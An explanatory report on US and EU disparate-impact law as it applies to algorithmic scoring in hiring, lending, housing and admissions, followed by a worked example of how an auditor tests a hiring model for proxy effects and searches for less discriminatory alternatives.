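In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that a power company could not require a diploma and test scores for better jobs, because these requirements excluded Black workers at a far higher rate than white workers and had no demonstrated link to job performance. Congress wrote this doctrine, known as disparate impact, into Title VII in 1991. Applicants must identify the practice that causes a disparity, and the employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

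Under the 1991 law, a court may also treat a whole decision process as one practice if an applicant shows that its elements cannot be separated for analysis. An applicant might therefore be able to challenge a complex hiring model without working out which of its features caused the gap.

The main housing decision is *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). The Fair Housing Act forbids refusing to rent or sell a home because of race, or to "otherwise make unavailable" a home for that reason. The Court held that these words refer to an action's result, not only its motive. It also held that a statistical disparity does not support a claim unless the plaintiff can point to a policy that caused it. A landlord's tenant-scoring model would be an obvious candidate for such a policy.

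### The federal retreat

President Trump signed an executive order in April 2025 that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible." The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, rescinded its guidance on disparate impact that year, as did the Justice and Energy departments, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

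The Justice Department then removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations in a final rule published on December 9, 2025, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The Transportation Department announced a similar repeal in June 2026, as reported in Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026).

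The Education Department followed on July 23 with a repeal that took effect immediately and without public comment, which ABC News called unusual for a major change. The department said the old standard had pushed schools and universities into racial balancing for fear of federal enforcement. Sixty civil rights and education groups replied that discrimination is not always explicit. In November the Justice and Education departments withdrew seven civil rights guidance documents, some on race-conscious admissions, according to The EDU Ledger's *Justice, Education Departments Withdraw Seven Civil Rights Guidance Documents* (2026).

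These repeals matter because only agencies could act on disparate impact under Title VI. If a college's essay-scoring model gives one racial group lower scores, though no one intended it, a student can no longer expect the Education Department to treat the disparity as a violation.

The change is less advanced in housing. On January 14, the Department of Housing and Urban Development, or HUD (2026), proposed removing its 2013 disparate impact rules, which set out what each side must prove. HUD said courts should decide these questions, according to Orrick's *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (2026). In August, HUD still described the repeal as a proposal. Even a final repeal would leave the 2015 decision in place, so tenants could still sue, but they would have to rely on court rulings about the burden of proof.

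Job applicants can also still sue under Title VII, but they have lost an agency that could investigate on their behalf. Rejected applicants seldom have the data on other applicants that a disparate-impact claim requires.

### The dispute over credit

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes most of the rules under ECOA, has gone further than HUD. Its final rule, published on April 22, 2026, states that ECOA does not allow disparate-impact claims. The bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

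ECOA makes it unlawful to discriminate against an applicant "on the basis of" race and other listed traits. The CFPB's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), argues that the Supreme Court has found disparate-impact liability in statutes that refer to the effects of an action, such as employment laws that mention actions that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker. ECOA has no such wording, so the bureau concludes that it covers only intentional discrimination. The bureau also worries that the threat of disparate-impact suits leads lenders to consider race when they design their policies.

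Most of the roughly 64,500 comments the bureau received opposed the change. Opponents pointed to a 1976 Senate report, which stated that courts and agencies could consider the effects of a lender's practices and cited *Griggs* as a guide. They also noted that ECOA makes intent a factor in setting punitive damages, which suggests that some violations are unintentional.

Their best argument comes from the 2015 housing decision, in which the Court held that the Fair Housing Act's section on home loans allows disparate-impact claims, although that section forbids only discrimination "because of" race. The CFPB answers that the Court explained this holding only briefly and relied on an earlier case in which nearby statutory language referred to effects, while ECOA has no such language anywhere. That difference is real, but the two laws use similar language about lending, so a court could reasonably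 read them the same way.

The bureau's reading does not bind the courts, because the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. The Ninth Circuit has held that ECOA allows disparate-impact claims, and two other appeals courts have assumed that it does without deciding the question. Fair housing groups sued over the new rule in May 2026. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), it is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau.

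Even if they don't, the rule may protect lenders in the meantime. ECOA shields a lender that follows an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down.

The Harvard ruling directly affected another part of the rule, which covers special purpose credit programs. ECOA lets lenders use these programs to offer loans to groups that would otherwise have trouble getting them. The bureau cited the ruling when it restricted the programs at for-profit lenders, out of concern that basing eligibility on race or sex might raise constitutional problems, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026).

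Some commenters argued that credit differs from admissions because a bank that approves one borrower does not have to reject another. If they are right, Roberts's zero-sum argument is weaker for loans than for admissions.

### When nobody chose the proxy

Suppose a bank uses one model for both mortgages and car loans. The model has no field for race, but it gives lower scores to people who shop at certain discount stores. It approves 70% of white applicants and 55% of Black applicants. Another model, almost as accurate, would approve 69% and 62%. Nobody at the bank thought about race when choosing the features.

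A rejected mortgage applicant can bring a disparate-impact claim under the Fair Housing Act. She would identify the model as the policy that caused the gap. The bank would defend it as a way to predict default, and she could then offer the second model as a less discriminatory alternative. She would not have to prove that shopping habits are a proxy for race.

A rejected car-loan applicant has no such claim under the CFPB's reading of ECOA. He would have to prove that someone chose the shopping data, or kept using it, at least partly because of its effect on Black applicants. The second model would help him only as evidence of motive, and often no one had that motive when a proxy emerged from model fitting.

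Supporters of the new rule told the CFPB that the ban on disparate treatment protects borrowers enough because it still covers lenders that intentionally use a proxy. The ban does protect borrowers from disguised discrimination, but it does not help the car-loan applicant, whose lender was not using a proxy to disguise discrimination.

Even with a disparate-impact claim, he could easily lose, because an accurate model often has a good business justification and many plaintiffs cannot identify an alternative that works as well. Losing the claim matters most when a fairer model exists that would cost the lender little, because disparate-impact liability gives the lender a reason to look for that model that a pure intent standard does not.

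Lenders would also be unwise to drop their disparate-impact reviews altogether. Mondaq advises them to focus on disparate treatment and proxy discrimination, but notes that disparate-impact liability continues under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws.

### State laws and their definitions of a proxy

California, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York still recognize disparate impact in lending, according to RiskTemplate (2026), a vendor of compliance documents. The Massachusetts attorney general has used the theory against a machine-learning model. In July 2025 Earnest Operations, a student-loan company, agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations about its underwriting, including that its model put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by scoring applicants partly on the average loan default rate at the college they had attended. The state did not have to show that Earnest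 chose this feature because of race.

New Jersey's Division on Civil Rights adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025, as the Justice Department was dropping its own. They apply to employment, housing and lending, and cover decisions that employers make with automated tools. The rules focus on the effect of a practice, so a plaintiff can use them without defining a proxy.

According to AI Law Tracker, Illinois House Bill 3773 has been in effect since January 1, 2026. It forbids employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against workers or applicants, even if the employer does not intend to discriminate. It also forbids them to use zip codes as a proxy for a protected class. The second ban is unclear about intent, because "use as a proxy" could mean choosing zip codes for their racial composition or merely using a model in which they stand in for race.

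California has the broadest definition. Employment regulations from its Civil Rights Council, in effect since October 2025, define a proxy as a characteristic or category closely correlated with a protected trait, without specifying how close the correlation must be. A characteristic can meet this definition even if no one uses it as a stand-in for the trait. The regulations forbid employers to use a proxy or an automated system in a way that discriminates, but they don't ban every proxy. They also make an employer's testing for bias relevant to its defense.

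Colorado does not define a proxy. Its first AI law, passed in 2024, would have required companies to guard against algorithmic discrimination, which it defined to include unlawful disparate impact. The law never took effect. The AI company xAI sued in April 2026, and a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The suit was still going in October (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*).

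In May 2026 Colorado replaced the law with *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), which applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. The new act drops the duties on algorithmic discrimination and the requirements for risk management programs and yearly impact assessments (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026, *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*). It focuses on telling people about automated decisions and letting them respond.

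The act covers education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. An organization must give notice before it uses a covered system. If the decision goes against someone, the organization has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in it. The person can then ask to correct inaccurate data and to have a trained reviewer reconsider the decision, where that is "commercially reasonable." But the Colorado General Assembly excluded predictions and scores from the right to correction, so an applicant could ask to correct a wrong grade in her file but not the score itself.

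A system is covered only if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. That could be hard to show for a score that admissions officers merely see. In the admissions experiment described earlier, a higher score had no statistically significant effect. The state's draft rules would presume an effect in some situations. Writing on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, Crenshaw (2026) asks the state to narrow that presumption (*Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*).

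The act relies on Colorado's existing law for discrimination itself, so whether an accidental proxy is unlawful depends on the older anti-discrimination statutes. Using an automated system is no defense. The act confirms that both the developer of a model and the organization using it may be liable, divides liability between them according to fault, and voids contracts in which one agrees to cover the other's liability for discrimination.

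The act may still help plaintiffs gather evidence. Organizations must keep records for three years, and these may include the model's version number and a log of changes. These would let an applicant identify which model scored her, but the act does not expressly require anyone to keep a working copy for her to test.

Only the attorney general can enforce the act's own duties. His office has said it will focus first on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objects that this statement does not bind future decisions. The attorney general must adopt final rules by January 1, the day the act takes effect.

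California's privacy regulations on automated decisions start on the same day but apply more narrowly. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they cover only systems that substantially replace human decision-making, and only businesses above certain size or data thresholds. An essay scorer like Virginia Tech's would fall outside them because a person makes the decision. Covered businesses must let people opt out or appeal to a human. An exception applies to tools that only assess a person's ability for admission or hiring, provided they work and do not unlawfully discriminate.

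### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American case on AI hiring tools is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, filed it in 2023, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). Workday sells software that employers use to manage and screen applications. Hale (2026) reported in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* that Mobley alleges the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him. His degree is from Morehouse, a historically Black college, so his résumé contained a clue to his race.

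In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco allowed Mobley's disparate-impact claims to proceed but dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. If he had needed to prove intent, as a rejected student must under Title VI, his race claim would have failed at that point, before he could obtain evidence about how the software worked.

She also held that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used it to screen applicants. Otherwise, when one company builds a model and another uses it, each could blame the other. In May 2025 she let Mobley notify other applicants over 40 that they could join his age discrimination claim.

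The case grew again in June 2026, when the court refused to dismiss further claims (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). These include disability discrimination and violations of California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*). Workday, which is based in California, had argued that the state's civil rights laws did not apply. The judge called this argument "odd" and thought it would expose the company to the laws of all 50 states and of other countries (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*).

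These rulings determine only which claims may go forward. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminates, and Mobley still has to show that it caused a disparity.

### The European approach

European Union law forbids indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact. Under a 2000 directive, a neutral rule that puts people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage is unlawful, whatever the intent behind it, unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The directive covers employment, education, and goods and services available to the public, including housing. The bank in the earlier example would have to justify its model for car loans as well as mortgages, and would find it hard to show that the model is necessary when a fairer one exists.

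EU law also treats some proxies as direct discrimination, which a defendant generally cannot justify. In *Dekker* (1990), the EU's Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, since only women can be refused for that reason. The employer's motive made no difference. This is close to Fagan's strictest test.

For looser proxies, the reason for a decision matters more. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had placed its meters six or seven meters up in a mostly Roma district, but at about eye level elsewhere. The Court of Justice said this would be direct discrimination if the company had acted for reasons related to ethnic origin. If not, it could still be indirect discrimination, so the company would have to justify the practice. In the United States, a plaintiff limited to an intent claim would lose if the company had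 no such reasons.

Data protection law also restricts the inputs. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation bans processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, with some exceptions. In a 2022 Lithuanian case, the Court of Justice held that a parallel ban on data about sexual orientation covers information that reveals it only indirectly, such as the name of an official's partner. By the same reasoning, a home-language field could count as sensitive data if it reveals an applicant's ethnic origin.

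It is unclear how far that reasoning extends. A partner's name supports a fairly direct inference about a person, while a shopping habit may be only weak evidence. If every weak clue counted as sensitive data, almost any résumé would contain some. But if each clue were judged separately, a developer could combine fifty weak ones to identify nearly everyone's origin without processing anything the law treats as sensitive.

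## How can an auditor test a scoring model for proxy effects?

Suppose a company uses a scoring model to choose 200 of its 2,000 job applicants for interviews. Half of the applicants belong to group A and half to group B. The model has no field for race, but it selects 120 people from group A and 80 from group B. Its score is a weighted sum of four inputs: a skills test, years of relevant experience, commute length and a communication rating. A language model assigns the communication rating, from 1 to 5, based on the applicant's letter. The company chose the weights by fitting the model to the first-year performance reviews of previous hires.

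No single test shows both that a model disadvantages a group and why, so an auditor has to combine several. The company and its figures are invented, but lenders, regulators and researchers use or propose these tests.

### Finding out who belongs to which group

Applicants' own answers are usually the most reliable source of demographic data, and the company can store them separately from the data it gives the model. But some people decline to answer, and if they do better or worse than others in their group, the audit will misstate the gap between groups.

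Many lenders have no such answers, because federal rules generally forbid them to ask about race except for home loans. They can estimate it with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). As *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) explains, BISG uses census figures on how common a surname is in each racial group and on the racial makeup of the area where the person lives. For each group, it multiplies

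(share of the group with this surname) × (group's share of the local population).

Dividing each product by the total for all groups gives the probability that the person belongs to that group. For example, suppose 0.6% of Black Americans and 0.1% of white Americans have a certain surname. In an area that is 20% Black and 80% white, the products are 0.12% and 0.08%, so someone with that surname has a 60% chance of being Black. In an area that is 5% Black and 95% white, the chance is 24%.

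The method would therefore probably classify a Black applicant with this surname as white if she lived in the second area. *STRATA* (2025) puts the method's overall error rate at 15.1% for voters in Florida and cites research finding that the method often misclassifies members of racial minorities as white if they live in affluent neighborhoods.

BISG also assumes that surname and location are unrelated within a racial group. *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) relaxes this assumption by adding state voter files, which show where people with each surname live. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024), which concerns LinkedIn's members, cites reports that BISG works less well for younger people, possibly because the census data behind it date from 2010. This is a drawback in audits of admissions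 or entry-level hiring, where applicants tend to be young.

These errors can make a gap look smaller or larger than it is. If BISG assigned a random 15% of each group in the example to the other, the selection rates would appear to be 11.4% and 8.6% instead of 12% and 8%. But errors that follow a pattern can make the gap look larger. If BISG misclassified only 150 members of group B, all from affluent areas, and the model had selected 24 of them, group A would appear to have 144 people selected out of 1,150, or 12.5%, and group B 56 out of 850, or 6.6%. *STRATA* cites a study of small-business lending in which such errors distorted the measured gaps in approval rates by up to 43%.

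*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) shows that the usual BISG estimate of a disparity is biased unless the outcome is unrelated to race among people with the same surname, location and other recorded characteristics. BISG gives two people with the same surname in the same area the same probability of belonging to each race. If a lender treats the Black one worse than the white one, the estimate averages out that difference, which may be what an auditor is looking for.

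The company in the example has its applicants' own answers about their race. If it had only their names and addresses, the auditor could not fairly judge the commute feature, because the estimate of race would also depend on where people lived.

### What the inputs reveal

To measure proxy capacity, the auditor trains a second model to predict each applicant's group from the four inputs, then tests it on applicants it has not seen. Given one applicant from each group, the model correctly identifies which is which 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That figure falls to 64% without the commute and rises to 85% with the full text of the letters.

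The scoring model could therefore reproduce a group difference, and the language model that reads the letters has even more clues. But neither result shows that the models use this information.

A result near 50% would be more informative, because a model cannot treat two groups differently on average if its inputs look the same in both. The auditor would still have to try more than one type of model, since a weighted sum misses features that reveal a trait only in combination. Weerts and colleagues offer their framework of proxy capacity and proxy use for finding preliminary "red flags", and caution that a model could pass and still discriminate.

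### Comparing selection rates

The model selects 12% of group A and 8% of group B, so group B's selection rate is 0.67 times group A's. A federal guideline published by the Department of Labor and other agencies sets the cut-off for this ratio at four-fifths, or 0.80. Enforcement agencies generally treat a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact, another term for disparate impact.

The auditor also checks whether chance could explain the gap. If both groups had the same underlying selection rate, the best estimate of it would be 10%, so

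z = (0.12 − 0.08) / √[0.10 × 0.90 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)] = 2.98.

A gap at least this large would then appear by chance only about three times in 1,000. The ratio and the z-score measure different things, and they can disagree:

| Applicants in each group | Selected from A | Selected from B | Ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 8 | 0.67 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 120 | 80 | 0.67 | 3.0 |
| 10,000 | 1,100 | 1,000 | 0.91 | 2.3 |

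A small employer can fail the four-fifths guideline by chance, while a large one can pass it with a gap that is almost certainly not due to chance. The ratio also depends on how selective the company is. If it interviewed 620 people from group A and 580 from group B, the gap would still be four percentage points, but the ratio would be 0.94.

The guideline may not last much longer. It belongs to the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under these rules, an employer whose procedure has an adverse impact must validate it by producing evidence that it predicts or measures job performance. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (June 2026), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they press employers to make decisions by race. The office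 also counted 34 "essential" items that an employer must document for one common type of validation study.

The following month the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) removed references to the guidelines from its federal hiring rules. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC planned to finalize its own rescission in November, effective January 2027, which would not change how other agencies apply the guidelines. In October the proposal was under White House review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

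Courts do not have to follow the Justice Department's opinion, and the department accepts in it that statistics can be one piece of evidence of intentional discrimination. Repealing the four-fifths guideline would not make comparing selection rates less informative, but the comparison can only show that the groups fared differently and cannot explain the difference.

### Comparing similar applicants

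Group A's average score is 3.0 points higher than group B's. The auditor next calculates how much each input contributes to this gap. Because the score is a weighted sum, an input's exact contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between the two groups' averages for that input.

| Input | Weight | Group A's average advantage | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills test | 0.5 per point | 1.2 points | 0.6 |
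| Experience | 1 per year | 0.4 years | 0.4 |
| Communication rating | 4 per point | 0.25 points | 1.0 |
| Commute | −0.2 per mile | 5 miles shorter | 1.0 |

Nobody could make such a table for Harvard's personal rating, because admissions officers did not use fixed weights and the database left out much of what they read. The company's auditor has every input to the model, so omitted-variable bias cannot affect an analysis of how the model produced the score.

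The two sides in the Harvard case also disagreed about which factors to control for, and an auditor faces the same question. If the auditor controls for all four inputs, the gap disappears, because the model gives the same score to any two people with the same inputs. That would be true of any model without a race field, however biased its weights, so a company that insisted on controlling for every input would always pass the test. The auditor therefore has to decide which inputs are legitimate reasons for a difference in scores.

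The skills test and experience are relatively easy to defend here. If the auditor accepts only those two, 2.0 of the 3.0 points remain unexplained. If the auditor also accepts the communication rating, as Judge Burroughs accepted the personal rating, 1.0 point remains. An honest report would give both figures and explain why the auditor accepted or rejected each input.

To help with that decision, the auditor can use the company's records to check whether commute length predicts performance reviews within group A and group B separately. In this case, it hardly does. It predicts reviews among all employees only because group B has longer commutes and lower reviews, so the model is using commute length mainly as a stand-in for group membership.

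An auditor can check the communication rating in a similar way. If employees from group B consistently get better reviews than employees from group A with the same rating, the rating probably understates group B's ability. But prejudiced supervisors could hide this bias by giving group B lower reviews too. The company also has reviews only for people it hired, who may not resemble the applicants it rejected.

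### Changing details and scoring the file again

The communication rating comes from a language model, so the auditor can test it in a way that nobody could test Harvard's readers. The auditor makes two versions of each of 400 letters, identical except that one has a name and club memberships typical of group A and the other has a name and club memberships typical of group B. The language model rates each version several times, and the auditor averages the ratings to reduce random variation.

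The group B versions score 0.05 points lower on average. If the differences between paired letters have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error is 0.5/√400, or 0.025, so the gap is two standard errors from zero and unlikely to be due to chance. With only 100 letters, the standard error would be 0.05, and the auditor could not distinguish the same gap from noise.

These details therefore account for about a fifth of the 0.25-point gap in communication ratings. The rest may reflect better letters from group A, or other clues that the auditor did not change. A difference in ratings between altered files is good evidence that the changed details affect the ratings, but the model may still have proxy effects if the auditor finds no difference.

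The problem is worse when a file contains many weak clues. In the earlier example, ten features together kept a gap of 0.85 points, but changing one of them moves a score by only 0.14. An auditor who changed them one at a time could conclude that each has only a minor effect. Changing all ten together would reveal the full difference, but the auditor would have to know about all ten.

Törnberg found opposite results for names and dialect, so it matters which detail an auditor changes. An auditor who rewrites a letter in another dialect also has to check whether the job requires Standard American English. If it does, some of the difference in communication ratings may be legitimate.

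A changed detail can also carry other information, such as a college's prestige. Karvonen and Marks's method for isolating the effect of race requires access to the numbers inside the model. A company that rents a closed language model usually doesn't have this access, and neither does its auditor.

The test should also match how the company uses the model, whether to score letters one at a time or to compare them side by side, because Kondapally and colleagues' results differed between the two. Auditors can guess less by having software propose details to change, as Arcuschin and colleagues did, but no such search can cover every clue in a letter.

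### Refitting without a suspect feature

The auditor now removes the commute variable and refits the model. The new version selects 110 people from group A and 90 from group B. The ratio rises to 0.82, just above the four-fifths threshold, and the z-score falls to 1.5.

The company compares the two models' accuracy on the records of 1,000 past hires that it did not use to fit either model. The original model correctly predicts for 780 of them whether they received a good review, and the refitted model does so for 772, a loss of 0.8 percentage points.

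The gap has shrunk by half. Some of what remains comes from skills and experience, and the communication rating probably now produces part of the effect that commute had. The result is also weak evidence about next year's applicants, because so few people were selected that the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.63 to 1.07.

Fagan proposes removing a feature correlated with a protected trait whenever the model stays equally accurate without it. He imagines an employer whose model picks 60 men and 40 women when it uses college major, and 50 of each when it doesn't. Both lists of 100 hires have a projected profit of $20 million, so the employer can't easily claim that it needs the feature.

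The choice is harder when a change helps one group and hurts another. In a variation on Fagan's example, adding military history balances the number of men and women but leads to fewer offers for Native Americans. An auditor who checked only for sex would count this as an improvement. Fagan suggests looking for the lowest average proxy power across protected traits, but an average can hide a large harm to a small group.

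### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

Dropping a feature is only one way to find a better model. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains that there are often many equally accurate ways to select people, some with a larger disparate impact than others. Researchers call this model multiplicity.

Two models can make the same number of errors but make them about different people. For example, suppose ten men and ten women apply for loans, and five of each can repay. One model wrongly approves two men and wrongly rejects two women. It is right about 16 of the 20 people, and it approves seven men and three women. Another model wrongly approves one man and one woman and wrongly rejects one of each. It is also right about 16 people, but it approves five men and five women.

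*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that a less discriminatory model with the same accuracy almost always exists. The improvement may be small, however, if the original model makes few errors, because there are few to redistribute.

Developers can look for alternatives by trying different features, settings and training labels. Black and colleagues cite research on tax audits in which models had a smaller disparate impact when they predicted how much money an audit would recover instead of whether there was fraud. That change required no new data. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) recommends comparing different types of model as a first step that takes little effort, because most existing methods search extensively within a single type.

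The best-documented search for a less discriminatory model at a real company took place at Upstart, which uses machine learning to assess borrowers. Upstart voluntarily let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found that the model approved Black applicants significantly less often than white applicants, then tested versions with subsets of its features and different settings. Several of these versions had a smaller disparity and performed about as well as the original.

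The monitor counted an alternative model as equivalent if its performance fell within the range of uncertainty around the original model's performance. Upstart declined to adopt the recommended approach, saying it "would unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models". The process ended in an impasse because the two sides could not agree on how to compare accuracy.

A search could also go on forever. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, offer a rule for when to stop. They consider a developer who repeatedly retrains a model with some random variation, such as a different sample of the training data, and keeps the acceptable version with the smallest disparity. The developer should stop when

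expected reduction in the gap from one more model ≤ cost of training it / value of reducing the gap by one unit.

If another model costs $1,000 to train and the company values each percentage-point reduction in the gap at $50,000, it should stop training models once it expects the next one to reduce the gap by less than 0.02 points. The company can't know this expected reduction in advance, but Hays and colleagues' method uses the models trained so far to calculate an upper limit on it that holds with high probability. The company could show this limit to a court.

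On public credit and housing data, the gain from each new model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases it was extremely small after fewer than ten. The method shows only that more retraining of the same kind is unlikely to help. A company that relied on it to stop after ten models might still find a much better one by removing commute from the inputs.

A company that searches many models may also pick one whose gap looks small only by chance. If 60 models all had a true gap of four percentage points, and the company tested each on a fresh sample of 2,000 applicants, the smallest measured gap would typically be about 0.9 points. Testing all the models on the same applicants reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, so the company should choose a model using one set of applicants and confirm the result on another.

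### Who decides whether a loss of accuracy is acceptable?

The company's refitted model made eight more mistakes among 1,000 past hires, but the difference may be due to chance. The two models disagreed about 60 people. The original was right about 34 of them and the refitted model about 26. If the models were equally accurate in general, a split at least that uneven would happen more than a third of the time. The company would need the records of roughly 3,750 past hires to establish a true loss of 0.8 percentage points with reasonable confidence.

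The refitted model would probably count as equivalent under the reasoning of Upstart's monitor. The Office of Legal Counsel takes a much stricter view under Title VII. In its opinion, a job applicant who sues must show that the alternative is equally effective, including in cost, and if its cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable", the employer's judgement prevails.

Under that reading, the company could probably keep its original model, because the applicants would have to prove that the refitted model was just as good, and the evidence is inconclusive. If the company instead had to prove that the refitted model was worse, it would lose for the same reason.

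Whether an alternative must be equally effective is disputed. The Supreme Court adopted that requirement in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* on June 5, 1989. Two years later, Congress told courts to apply the law on alternative practices as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before the decision. Black and colleagues conclude that Congress meant to reject that part of *Wards Cove*, so an alternative need not perform identically and may involve some cost. The Office of Legal Counsel still cites *Wards Cove* for the requirement. It can also cite a 1988 opinion with the same language, though only four justices joined that opinion. The date Congress chose supports Black and colleagues' reading, but it doesn't settle what standard should apply instead.

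Regulators have been inconsistent about whether an alternative can be more costly. Hays and colleagues note that HUD said in 2020 that a housing provider need not accept "materially greater costs", then said in 2023 that some increase in cost would not rule out an alternative. Black and colleagues point to cases against the lending arms of Honda and Toyota in which the CFPB identified alternatives that would have reduced the companies' interest revenue.

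Fagan imagines a feature that raises annual profit by $100 per employee but leaves the workforce with far more of one sex than the other. He observes that a court that orders the employer to drop the feature in effect replaces the goal of maximum profit with a goal of slightly lower profit. He thinks courts might adopt a standard of "practical equivalence" to avoid arguing over such small differences. A judge would then have to decide a question of values as well as statistics.

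An auditor also needs to examine how the company measures accuracy. Black and colleagues warn that a company could define good performance so narrowly that every alternative fails, and argue that it should have to justify its definition. In the example, accuracy means predicting supervisors' reviews. If supervisors underrate group B, a model that judged its members correctly would appear less accurate.

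### Who has the data?

Each test requires a different kind of access:

| Test | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Selection rates | Each applicant's group and result |
| Gap among similar applicants | The same records, plus the model's inputs |
| Altered files | Permission to run the model |
| Refitting and searching for alternatives | Training data, labels and a way to rebuild the model |

SFFA obtained Harvard's applicant records because it had sued and the court could order disclosure. Outside auditors rarely have comparable access. Published audits of language models mostly use invented applications, which researchers can run through any public model. These audits reveal a model's tendencies, but not how it behaves with a particular company's prompt and applicants.

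Some public data may also disappear. On July 21, 2026, the EEOC (2026) proposed ending the annual reports in which employers summarize the race and sex of their employees, along with the related record-keeping rules. The reports don't cover applicants, so they can't show a hiring model's selection rates, but they can help identify employers that deserve a closer look.

The company has the best access, but the legal risk of finding a disparity may discourage it from looking. The Office of Legal Counsel also objects that the Uniform Guidelines lead employers to study the racial effects of almost every practice, since employers often cannot know whether a practice has an adverse impact until they do. Employers that share this concern may stop doing such studies.

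### Who should have to search?

Black and colleagues want developers to bear the burden of looking for alternatives. Developers already try many versions of a model to find the most accurate one, so also measuring each version's disparity adds little work. Plaintiffs often lack the money, expertise and data to do the same. The monitor at Upstart needed most of two years even with the company's cooperation, and Upstart changed its model before the monitor could recommend an alternative.

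Under one proposal, a company defending a model with a disparate impact would have to show that it made a reasonable search for less discriminatory alternatives before using the model. The company would need a way to collect or estimate applicants' race, measure disparities, look for alternatives, record why it stopped looking and decide when to adopt an alternative it found. A larger disparity would justify a more expensive search. Plaintiffs could still win by finding an alternative that the company had missed.

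The idea has some basis in older law. In *Robinson v. Lorillard Corp.* (1971), a federal appeals court required an employer to show that no acceptable alternative would serve its purpose equally well with a smaller racial impact. Employers are also supposed to look for alternatives when they validate a test under the Uniform Guidelines, which the EEOC is now trying to repeal.

Fagan would leave the burden on plaintiffs, mainly because he does not trust defendants to search honestly. A company that benefits from its current model has a reason to stop early, and a court would have to study a complicated record to decide whether the search had been reasonable. He instead proposes a competition in which the court sets aside test data that represent the company's applicants, and neither side sees the data until both have built their models. The model that achieves the company's goal with the least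 proxy power wins.

The competition lets a judge compare results without understanding how either model works. It could even test a human committee, if the plaintiff built a model that chose equally good people with a smaller disparity. Fagan thinks plaintiffs could fund their models through class actions, lawyers who take a share of the winnings, or a philanthropist.

He also foresees that a university could cheat by choosing its students through a hidden process, then searching its records for an innocent-looking formula that produces the same list. To prevent this, he suggests making universities announce their selection algorithm at the start of the year or use the same one for several years.

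His proposal depends on plaintiffs having enough data, as he acknowledges. He suggests that courts could use synthetic data, artificial records that imitate real ones. But these records would have to reproduce how race, the inputs and later performance are related among the company's applicants, which is what the two sides dispute. Plaintiffs would also need their own training data, and public data sets are unlikely to contain this company's communication ratings or performance reviews.

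Upstart's case gives each side some support. As Black and colleagues argue, the developer could probably have found alternatives much faster than an outsider did. But the company rejected the results by disputing how to measure accuracy, and a company with a duty to search could do the same. The two proposals are compatible, since a court could require the company to document its search and then let plaintiffs try to beat the result on test data that neither side had seen. For plaintiffs, access to the data may matter more than the formal burden of proof. Without that access, they can't show that a better model exists, even if the company could have found one quickly.

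## May a developer use race data to remove a proxy effect?

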